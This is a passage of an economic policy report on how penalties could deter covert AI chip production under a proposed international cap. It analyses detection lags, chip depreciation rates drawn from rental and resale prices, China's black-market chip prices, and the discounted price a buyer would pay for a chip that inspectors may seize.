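# Deterring covert AI chip production when discovery comes late and chips lose value

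## Why the timing of discovery matters under a cap on AI chips

A production cap on AI chips would be an agreed limit on how many chips factories may make in a given period. Researchers have proposed such caps as part of international agreements to slow or halt the development of advanced AI, because large AI systems need many specialised chips, which very few companies can make. By making chips scarce, a cap would also increase what a company can earn by making some in secret. Covert production means making AI chips above the cap, or outside declared plants, without reporting them. Inspectors might take two or three years to find it. By then the cheater may have collected most of the profit, and the chips may have lost so much value that confiscating them recovers little. Whoever sets the penalties therefore has to consider when a violation is likely to be discovered, as well as whether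 it will be.

### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The computing power of AI chips is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales* describes a database, kept by the research group Epoch AI, that converts other chips into this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. If a cap counted chips instead of H100-equivalents, companies could still add computing power by making each chip faster.

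Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic (the part that calculates), while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the two. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after making the main components, according to Epoch AI, so even a company that cheats quickly has to wait before it earns revenue.

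Epoch AI estimates that five chip buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

### Proposals for a cap

The most concrete text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs until developers can carry them out safely. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Plants that cannot be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

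The article's last paragraph allows, but does not require, the coalition's Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. The draft gives no figure, but describes a limit that would let countries replace ageing chips and expand modestly while preventing any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing ahead. Scher and colleagues also consider banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible, though this would mean losing whatever good the chips would have done.

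*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes national quotas instead, modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled substances and the output targets of the oil exporters' group OPEC. Chipmakers would need licences, and a company that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could face fines, the loss of its licence or a cut-off from lithography machines and design software. The paper doesn't specify the size of the fines or discuss how large they would have to be to deter anyone.

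Few people propose a cap, even among those who want strong agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only these two include one. Others rely on tracking chips or monitoring their use. Inspections could also help enforce a cap. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections of chip plants to check, among other things, that they make no more than a maximum number of chips.

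No production cap is in force anywhere, and none appears close. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The United States and China have agreed on smaller steps. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls at that meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Because there is no cap to study, evidence about penalties has to come from related areas, such as chip markets, smuggling cases and arms control.

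Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret plant could not make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, covert production would have to happen at declared plants. A plant with a legitimate business could run more wafers than it reports, or record good chips as defective and secretly ship them out. A state with its own supply chain could do this more easily than a company under foreign inspection, and Scher and colleagues point out that China is developing such a chain.

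### Scarcity rent

Commercial cheaters want to capture scarcity rent, the part of a chip's price above its production cost that exists because supply is limited. In an ordinary market, a high margin attracts more production, which eventually lowers the price. A cap prevents producers who obey it from responding this way, so the margin stays high, and anyone who can make an extra chip undetected earns that margin.

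AI chips already sell for far more than they cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares this estimated cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. Memory costs about $2,900, packaging $1,100 and logic $900, and most of the rest covers units that fail in packaging. Not all of the margin is scarcity rent, because the selling price also has to pay for research and development and software, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. But a cheater who copies an existing design doesn't have to recover those costs, so nearly the whole gap is profit.

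Suppose someone makes 100,000 undeclared chips at $10,000 each and sells them at $30,000 each. They spend $1 billion and take in $3 billion, so the rent, G, is $2 billion, or $20,000 a chip. The selling price is close to that of an H100 in 2025, when a set of 16 cost about $500,000 by Scher and colleagues' figures. The production cost is somewhat above the B200 estimate, to allow for the expense of hiding the work. Under a tight cap the selling price could well be higher, which would make $2 billion an underestimate.

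The example also assumes that the extra chips do not lower the price. This seems reasonable relative to the existing stock, since 100,000 chips are about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the whole world. The assumption would be less safe if the cap allowed only a million new chips a year, because the undeclared batch would then add a tenth to that year's supply of new chips.

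### Becker's one-period rule

How large a penalty would outweigh $2 billion? The usual starting point in economics is Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offence as a choice like any other. People break the law when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in some other way. If p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and U the value the offender places on an outcome, the expected value of offending is

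p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average result, this reduces to Y − p × f. Writing G for the gain and F for the penalty, and assuming that honest behaviour brings no extra profit, the penalty deters when

p × F ≥ G.

If covert production would gain a violator $2 billion, a $2 billion penalty is enough to deter it only if conviction is certain. The penalty has to be $4 billion if the probability of conviction is one half, and $20 billion if it is one in ten.

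The gain Y appears in both halves of the first formula, so a convicted offender keeps the proceeds and pays the penalty f out of them. That penalty therefore includes any profits the offender is ordered to hand over (disgorgement). Disgorgement alone deters only when detection is certain. If the chip seller has an even chance of being caught and would only have to give back the $2 billion, the expected profit is still $1 billion.

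Only the product of p and F matters to a risk-neutral offender, so Becker concluded that a government could save money on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more heavily. This conclusion fails for offenders who like risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally higher punishment. Becker's broader aim was to minimize the total loss to society, including the cost of enforcement, and some crime usually remains at that minimum. The sponsors of a chip cap would presumably tolerate far fewer violations, because they fear that a single large one might cause a catastrophe.

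### The missing dates

Becker's condition does not include timing. He counts the offences a person commits in a given period, and places the gain, the conviction and the punishment in that same period. He discounts the earnings a prisoner loses over the length of a sentence, but he does not discount the punishment for the delay between the crime and the sentence. This omission hardly matters for a burglar whom the police catch within a month.

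The timing of discovery matters a great deal for undeclared chips. Suppose inspectors find all 100,000 while they are still in the maker's warehouse. Seizure alone costs the maker $1 billion, before any fine. Suppose instead that inspectors find out three years after the sale. The maker has had its $3 billion for most of that time, the chips are in other companies' data centres, and each is worth less than the $30,000 it sold for (how much less depends on the market and on the cap itself). Seizing them would hurt the buyers and cost the maker nothing. Both cases count as detection, so the one-period rule would give them the same p.

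A penalty also deters less the later it comes. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by cheating and is certain to be fined $2.5 billion. The fine passes Becker's test because it exceeds the gain by half a billion. Now suppose the detection lag, the time from the violation to its discovery, is three years, and the enforcement lag, the time from discovery until the company feels the penalty, is two more. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, it values that fine today at about $1.55 billion. If the $2 billion gain arrives soon after production, it outweighs the fine, and cheating pays even though the company knows it will be caught.

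Later economists added time to the model. Miceli (2009), in *Deterred or Detained?*, models an offender who earns a steady gain until capture, faces a constant chance of capture, and discounts both the gain and the punishment. If the chance of capture is one in four a year, the offender is caught after four years on average. Capture also ends the offender's gains, so early discovery has a deterrent effect separate from the punishment. Whether this holds for covert chip production depends on who is cheating.

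### Three kinds of cheater

A firm that makes chips and sells them collects its gain all at once, within months of production. Once the buyer has paid, later discovery doesn't reduce that gain. Deterrence then depends entirely on the penalty, and on whether the firm still exists and can pay when the penalty is due. Of the three cheaters, this one least resembles Miceli's offender.

Designing chips for one's own use is an established business. Epoch AI notes that Google was for years the only direct customer for its TPU chips. A firm that keeps its covert chips and runs them itself gains month by month, as the chips train models or serve customers. If inspectors find the chips halfway through their working life, they can switch the chips off and prevent further gain, but the firm may already have made most of it, since a new chip earns more than an old one.

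The third cheater is a state that wants an AI capability for military or strategic reasons and may not care about the $2 billion. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects among the main threats to their agreement. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about three hours. Crossing that limit would not in itself give the state a decisive capability, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. But the state would have months or years to keep training, and what it trained would outlast the chips. Inspectors who then seized the hardware would be too late, because the trained model is a file that the state can copy and hide.

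Becker's rule is hard even to state for this case, because the gain, G, has no market price and the penalty, F, is not a fine that a court can collect. The draft agreement also requires its Executive Council to reach consensus on every proactive decision, so the United States and China could apparently each veto a decision to punish their own violations.

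## How fast AI chips lose value, with and without a cap

The faster AI chips lose value, the less a late confiscation costs the holder of undeclared chips. The depreciation rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which the income a chip can earn falls. Until late 2025, most of the industry expected old AI chips to lose value fast. In 2026 their rental prices rose instead, and one recent model sold second-hand for more than it had cost new. A production cap would probably slow depreciation further, by an amount that depends on what the cap counts.

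### Four kinds of decline

An AI chip can stop working, or it can keep working but fall behind newer designs, earn less rent per hour, or sell for less. People who say a chip "lasts" three or six years may mean any of these four changes, which can happen at different times.

There is little evidence on how often AI chips physically fail. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect estimated that data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells) last one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. This isn't a measured failure rate, and it looks too short. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted three years on average, only about one in seven would still work after six years. Yet Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says that A100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020) sold six years ago still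 run at full utilisation. Kress didn't say what share of them had survived, and Nvidia gains if customers believe its chips last. Still, cloud companies are renting out A100s under contracts that run for years, which suggests they don't expect most of the chips to fail soon.

Chip failures reduce an owner's income on top of any decline in rents, because only working chips earn rent. If rents fall at a rate of 0.20 a year and 3% of the owner's chips fail each year, the batch's total income falls at a rate of about 0.23 a year.

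AI chips have fallen behind newer chips much faster than they have failed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips (such as the B200 and B300) now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) did a year earlier. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. The comparison probably includes a year of software improvements, some of which would speed up the older chips too.

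Customers pay far less than 30 times as much to rent a newer generation of chip. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, an H200 for $4.56 and a B200 for $6.75. The H100 thus earned about half as much as the B200, which is two to three years newer. This implies that an H100 loses value relative to new chips at a rate of roughly 0.24 to 0.36 a year. The H100's rent had nevertheless risen 22% in the month before that reading, so a chip can fall behind newer ones while its income grows.

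### Turning prices into a depreciation rate

Rental prices come closest to what δ is meant to capture. If a chip rents for P₀ at the start of a period and P₁ at the end, t years later, then

δ = ln(P₀ / P₁) / t,

where ln is the natural logarithm. After t years the chip earns e^(−δt) of its original income. A δ of 0.2 corresponds to a fall of 18% in one year and a δ of 0.6 to a fall of 45%. If rents rise, δ is negative.

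The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* provides a worked example. In the first half of 2023 the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.70 and $3.40 per hour, with a midpoint of $3.05. By October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95, with a midpoint of $1.70. The two dates are about two and a half years apart, so

δ = ln(3.05 / 1.70) / 2.5 = 0.585 / 2.5 ≈ 0.23.

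SemiAnalysis publishes the prices but no depreciation rate. This δ and those that follow are calculations from published prices.

The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on which price series is used. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, which combines prices from many sources and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. It fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, which gives a δ of 0.48, about twice the rate from the contracts. It then hardly moved until March 2026, although contract prices first fell and then jumped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that advertised prices often change only after the contract market has shifted, and that most rental business is on contracts of six months or longer. For a cheater who rents out undeclared chips to a few trusted customers, privately negotiated contracts seem the better guide.

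### What an H100 has earned since 2023

In October 2025, when its contract price hit a low of $1.70, the H100 seemed to be losing value as computer hardware usually does. Blackwell chips offered much cheaper computing, and most people in the market expected them to push Hopper rents down considerably. Instead, contract prices rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. From early 2023 to March 2026, δ averaged only about 0.09.

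SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand, especially from AI agents that write software and from media generation. Supply also tightened. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. By March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the same rate customers had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran for four years.

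Later figures come from different indexes, which give different price levels. Ornn's $3.28 in September was up from $2.69 a month before. In mid-October one index of actual transactions was at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure is based on only 36 listings. On 22 November 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% over the past year. It added that some analysts attribute the rise to tight credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

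The boom may be ending, at least for the newest chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell 5.7% while rents for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These swings show that nobody designing a deterrent can fix δ in advance from a few years of prices. A treaty drafted in October 2025 would have assumed quite rapid depreciation, and that assumption would have stopped matching market prices within months.

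### Resale prices and the dispute over useful life

Second-hand prices follow a similar pattern. In September 2026 Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price benchmarks, valued used B200s at 158% of their launch price of about a year earlier (MPAK, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*, 2026). The H100 had kept more than half of its original price after four years, and the A100 about a quarter after six. Silicon Data has a stake in this market because its founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports. Buyers there have asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips at a time, mostly H100s and A100s, so an enforcer who seized such chips today could probably sell them.

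| Price series | Period | Change | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental contracts (SemiAnalysis) | Early 2023 to October 2025 | $3.05 to $1.70 | 0.23 |
| H100, one-year rental contracts (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | −0.78 |
| H100, composite rental index (SemiAnalysis) | Late 2023 to July 2025 | $6.62 to $2.79 | 0.48 |
| A100, resale (MPAK) | 2020 to September 2026 | 100% to 25% | 0.22 |
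| H100, resale (MPAK) | September 2022 to September 2026 | 100% to over 50% | below 0.17 |
| B200, resale (MPAK) | One year to September 2026 | 100% to 158% | −0.46 |

A resale price can rise even when the chip's rent does not. Suppose a chip earns R a year, the income falls at rate δ, and the buyer discounts future money at rate r. The buyer should then be willing to pay about

R / (r + δ).

With r at 0.1, a buyer who expects a δ of 0.6 will pay 1.4 times the first year's income. If the buyer's expectation falls to 0.2, the price rises to 3.3 times that income. Part of the increase in used prices in 2026 may reflect buyers expecting a lower δ, and those expectations could reverse just as quickly. Resale prices are therefore a poor measure of δ over short periods, but they matter for setting penalties because they are what a seller of covert chips receives.

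The argument over how long chips stay useful became heated in November 2025, when Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused the large cloud companies of understating their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Companies spread the cost of chips over the years they expect to use them, so a company that buys $60 billion of chips deducts $10 billion a year from its profits if it assumes a six-year life, or $20 billion a year if it assumes three. Burry argued that lives of five or six years were unrealistic when Nvidia was releasing a new architecture roughly every year.

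A chip whose income falls at rate δ earns 1/δ years' worth of its starting income in total, so a chip that earns a steady income for five years is comparable to one with a δ of 0.2, and a two-year life to a δ of 0.5. When Burry made the accusation, the composite index implied a life of a little over two years and the contract prices a little over four, so the recent past gave him some support.

Prices then moved against the prediction. Tom's Hardware reports that CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price as soon as their contract expired. If that contract had lasted two years, δ would be about 0.03. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a signed contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that prices for older chips were at or above their level years earlier. The signed contract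 is better evidence than his remark, because CoreWeave has an interest in saying that older chips hold their value.

These cases don't settle whether Burry was wrong about the accounts, because the $176 billion covers three years, two of which are still to come. They do show that releasing a new architecture every year doesn't by itself make old chips worthless. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers one reason old chips might continue to hold value. It argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older GPUs useful. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. If the paper is right, the value of older GPUs depends partly on a supply of good free models, which an international agreement might restrict.

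### Whether a cap would slow depreciation

An H100 performs the same number of operations per second in its fifth year as in its first. What changes is how much customers will pay for those operations, and this depends on how much other computing power is available. The effect of a cap follows from this. Suppose total computing power grows at a yearly rate s, demand at any given price grows at a rate d, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price (with ε equal to 1, they use 1% less when the price rises by 1%). Then the rent on an existing chip falls at

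δ = (s − d) / ε.

This formula is a simplification made for this report, not taken from a published model of chip caps. It treats all computing power as interchangeable and ignores running costs. With ε at 1, supply growing at 0.6 and demand at 0.4, δ is 0.2. If a cap cuts supply growth to 0.1 and leaves demand alone, δ becomes −0.3, so rents rise by about a third each year. A binding cap would therefore tend to protect the value of existing chips, including undeclared ones.

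The first reason to doubt that depreciation would disappear is that designers would keep improving chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes a limit that would let countries replace ageing chips. If owners replaced 15% of their chips each year with ones twice as powerful, the number of chips would stay constant but total computing power would grow by 15% a year. With flat demand, that gives a δ of about 0.14. A cap on total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, would prevent this growth, and δ would be close to zero. So the unit used for the cap also affects how fast covert chips lose value.

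Even with a limit on H100-equivalents, newer chips would have advantages that the unit doesn't measure, such as more memory or lower power use. For example, the H200 rents for more than the H100, though both belong to the Hopper generation. Where electricity is scarce, an owner may retire an old chip that still works to make room for one that does more with the same power. A cap would limit how many owners could replace chips this way in a given year.

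An agreement would also change demand. The same draft forbids large training runs, so it would remove some of today's most eager customers. If they all left when the agreement took effect, rents would drop once, and δ might be no higher afterwards than before. If demand kept shrinking, as researchers moved to other work or companies gave up planned products, chips could depreciate even with no new supply. Better software gets more useful work out of each chip, which lowers the price of that work just as extra supply would, but it also gives people more reasons to want chips.

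Finally, the cap might end. If the agreement collapsed and factories resumed full production, the scarcity that had kept up the value of old chips would soon disappear. A buyer who thought this likely would pay less for a chip, even if its rent were not falling.

A cap seems more likely to slow depreciation than to speed it up, provided that it binds and people expect it to hold. Confiscation would then hurt whoever holds the chips even if discovery comes late, because chips seized after three years might still be valuable. But the scarcity that keeps chips valuable would also give a cheater several more years of high income from undeclared chips, for as long as they stay hidden.

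### China as the nearest example

China offers the closest real comparison to a production cap, because US export controls prevent Nvidia from selling it the best chips while demand there remains strong. In 2024 the controls had little visible effect on prices. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against $10 in the United States. Banned chips were still reaching China, and a limit that is evaded creates little scarcity. The same would presumably be true of a production cap.

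By April 2026 the price of B300 servers in China had nearly doubled to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) because a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply, traders told The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The price passed 8 million yuan in June, compared with about $400,000 in the United States, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Dealers in Shenzhen were asking more than 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on 10 October, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026). By late November the highest offers had reached $3.4 million, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the markup over US prices at five to six times. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cites a price of $3 million from the South China Morning Post in early December.

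Older chips became more expensive too, which is more relevant to δ. In June, servers using the six-year-old A100 design sold for up to $82,000, about three times their earlier price (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Shenzhen resellers said in December that they had run out of B300 servers, and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. A cap would support old chips' prices in the same way, because customers who can't get the new model bid for the old one.

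The best comparison covers only a few weeks. On 16 November a US rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. 方 reports that B300 rents in China then rose by nearly 10%, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. The chip gained value where supply was restricted, while losing value where supply was plentiful. The rule may have caused some of the American fall by driving Chinese customers out of data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, describes a dealer's claim that the rule set off a surge of B300 sales, with thousands reportedly on offer.

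The Chinese prices are an imperfect guide to a global cap, mainly because they reflect a sudden tightening of supply. A sudden shortage raises the price of every chip once, but δ is meant to describe how prices change in the years afterwards. If A100 prices tripled in half a year, the formula gives a δ of −2.2, but no one should expect prices to keep rising that fast. A cap would probably cause a similar jump when it began, followed by a slower trend about which the Chinese data contain little information.

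The prices are also unreliable, because many are asking prices in a market full of middlemen and fraud. 财经杂志 followed a broker who went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying. The broker found 40 or 50 other brokers but no owner, and after two months had not completed a single sale. Sellers must also charge for the risk of arrest and confiscation, so not all of the markup is scarcity rent.

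China also has more alternatives than the world would have under a cap. Semafor reports that some of China's largest technology companies were rushing to get Huawei chips in the spring, and buyers have adapted gaming GPUs for AI work. A global cap that covered Huawei would remove its chips as an alternative, but the cap might not cover gaming GPUs, which would then limit how high prices could rise.

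Buyers in China face a political risk similar to the risk that a cap might end. President Trump has said that the United States may allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer hardware exists. The owner of a $3 million server with eight chips would have to earn about $17 an hour from each chip, running nonstop, to recover that price in two and a half years, even before paying for electricity. That is more than twice the American rent. Buyers who pay that much must expect very high Chinese rents or a shortage that outlasts the president's timetable, unless they plan to resell the server first.

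### Three values for later calculations

The evidence doesn't establish a single rate, so the penalty calculations use a low, a middle and a high value. The percentages are the share of its starting income that a working chip still earns.

| δ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |

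The low value, 0, represents a binding cap on computing power rather than on the number of chips, with demand and supply staying roughly matched. Rents could well rise for a time, as they did in 2026, but it would be risky to set a penalty that relies on them rising for years more.

The middle value, 0.2, is close to what H100 contracts showed before the shortage and what A100 resale prices have shown over six years. It also suits a cap that limits the number of chips but lets better designs replace old ones.

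The high value, 0.6, is a faster decline than any long-run average in these prices, although the composite index fell at about that rate from early 2025 to July 2025. It represents a world where the cap leaks badly, demand collapses, or the agreement ends and new chips flood the market. It is the least likely of the three values under a working cap, but it is worth testing because a chip found after three years would then earn only a sixth of what it did at first, and seizing it would accomplish very little.

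## Who collects the gain, and how soon

At a δ of 0.6, a three-year-old chip earns a sixth of what it did at first, but whoever holds the chip by then bears that loss. A seller of undeclared chips has already been paid. A firm that runs its own chips loses future income when inspectors arrive, and δ determines how much income that is, though a state may not want the income at all.

### Sellers get their money at delivery

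The firm in the running example collects its whole $2 billion gain once buyers pay for its 100,000 chips, and some of the money may arrive before delivery. According to the US Department of Justice, a defendant named Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company Hao Global received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme. They were middlemen who bought finished chips, so they are only loosely comparable to a covert manufacturer. But if a manufacturer's customers advanced a similar share of the price, the money would cover almost all of the $1 billion production cost, and the firm would risk little of its own capital.

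A company can collect the money from illegal sales years before it is penalized. Morales (2026) reports in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* that Bosch, the German engineering company, sold Huawei $72 million of export-controlled goods and software between 2020 and 2024. The penalty came in June 2026, up to six years after the first sales.

### Users earn theirs over years

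In the terms of the resale formula, where R is the first-year income and r the discount rate, income that arrives after t years is worth R × e^(−(r+δ)t) today, and a chip's lifetime income is worth R / (r + δ). The share of that lifetime value collected by year T is

1 − e^(−(r+δ)T).

The table uses r = 0.1. The last column shows how long a firm needs to recover a $10,000 production cost from a chip with a lifetime value of $30,000.

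| δ | Collected after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 39% | 4.1 years |
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% | 59% | 78% | 1.4 years |
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% | 7 months |

If inspectors seize the chips after two years, a user whose chips don't depreciate has collected less than a fifth of their value and lost money on them. If the chips depreciate at a rate (δ) of 0.6, the user has collected three quarters of their value and made a good profit.

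A real chip's earnings fall between these extremes. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) calculates the yearly cash from an H100 bought in the second half of 2023. After running costs, the chip earned about $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Zeoli expects about $12,000 in each of the next three years. The six-year total is roughly $101,000, half of it earned in the first two years. A smooth decline with a δ of about 0.24 would give the same split, so the middle value of 0.2 is a fair approximation for this chip.

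Only the rents for the first three years come from the market. Zeoli assumes that the owner pays $40,000 for the chip and its share of the server, network and storage, rents it out 70% of the time, and spends $0.40 per hour on power and space. Zeoli also assumes a rent of $2.35 per hour in years four to six. Raising that rent to $2.75, the spot price in mid-September 2026, would lower the share earned in the first two years from 50% to 46%.

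Zeoli's third-year figure also depends on the use of spot prices. It implies an average rent of about $2.80 per hour. The one-year contracts that SemiAnalysis tracked in roughly the same year cost less, at $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the owner would have netted between about $8,000 and $12,000 with the same utilisation, or between $11,000 and $17,000 if the customer paid for every hour. A covert owner would probably depend on private contracts, so might have earned less than Zeoli's owner unless customers also paid for idle hours.

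Hardware failure would hardly shorten the time a covert user could earn income from its chips. Zeoli cites records from Delta, a US supercomputer where operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. Even slow inspectors would probably end the income before breakdowns did.

A user who rents chips to others can collect sooner than the table shows by asking for payment in advance. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that some customers were prepaying more than 20% on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual. On a four-year H100 contract at $2.35 per hour, 20% is about $16,500, more than the $10,000 production cost in the example. By mid-2026, some GPU rental companies could get prepayments large enough to pay for an entire cluster (SemiAnalysis, 2026). A firm that did this with undeclared chips would be in nearly the same position as a seller, and its customers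 would have paid for computing they might never receive.

### What buyers pay if inspectors may seize the chip

A seller collects the whole gain at delivery, but its size can still depend on δ. A buyer who knows a chip is undeclared will pay less for it, because inspectors may take it away.

The discount can be derived from the same income stream. The derivation and the worked figures are this report's own. Let λ be the detection rate, the chance per year that inspectors discover the chip while it is still hidden, and assume that λ is constant and that they seize the chip at once. The probability that the buyer still has the chip after t years is e^(−λt). The expected income at that time, discounted to today, is therefore R × e^(−(r+δ+λ)t), and adding this up over all future years gives

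price of a covert chip = R / (r + δ + λ).

The risk of seizure affects the price in the same way as faster depreciation. The next table uses a legal price of $30,000, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, which means discovery takes two years on average.

| δ | First-year income rate, R | Price of a legal chip | Price of a covert chip | Seller's profit at a $10,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
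| 0.2 | $9,000 | $30,000 | $11,250 | $1,250 |
| 0.6 | $21,000 | $30,000 | $17,500 | $7,500 |

At the middle value, the profit on 100,000 chips drops from $2 billion to $125 million, before any fine. The profit column also applies to a firm that makes chips and runs them itself, since it knows their status. In this example, seizure alone deters production only when δ is below 0.15, meaning chips keep most of their value from year to year.

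The same formula shows how quickly inspectors must work if they rely on seizure alone. With P as the legal price and C as the production cost, covert production stops paying when

λ ≥ (r + δ) × (P − C) / C.

With the table's prices, the average detection lag would have to be at most five years at a δ of 0, 20 months at 0.2 and between eight and nine months at 0.6. These limits shrink if chips are cheaper to make. If a B200 costs $6,400 to make, as Epoch AI estimates, they fall to 2.7 years, 11 months and less than five months.

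Deterrence is stronger if inspectors also seize the equipment used with the chips. Epoch AI's cost estimate covers only the chip module, but a buyer also needs a server and a network. Suppose these cost another $10,000 per chip, in line with Zeoli's total of $40,000, and inspectors seize them too. At a δ of 0.2, an informed buyer would pay $15,000 for the package. That leaves only $5,000 for the chip, so the seller would lose money. Seizure alone would now deter covert production up to a δ of 0.4.

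The table could also mislead someone designing a cap, because it fixes the legal price at $30,000. To be worth that much, a chip that depreciates slowly needs to earn only $3,000 a year, while one that depreciates fast has to earn $21,000 a year at first. If initial income instead stays at $9,000 a year and the cap lowers δ from 0.2 to 0, the legal price rises to $90,000. An informed buyer will then pay $15,000 for a covert chip, up from $11,250. The threat of seizure now removes five sixths of the chip's value instead of five eighths, but the seller's profit still rises from $1,250 to $5,000 because the chip is worth more to begin with. Whoever sets the penalties would need to redo the calculation with the prices that hold under the cap.

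### Buyers who don't know, and buyers out of reach

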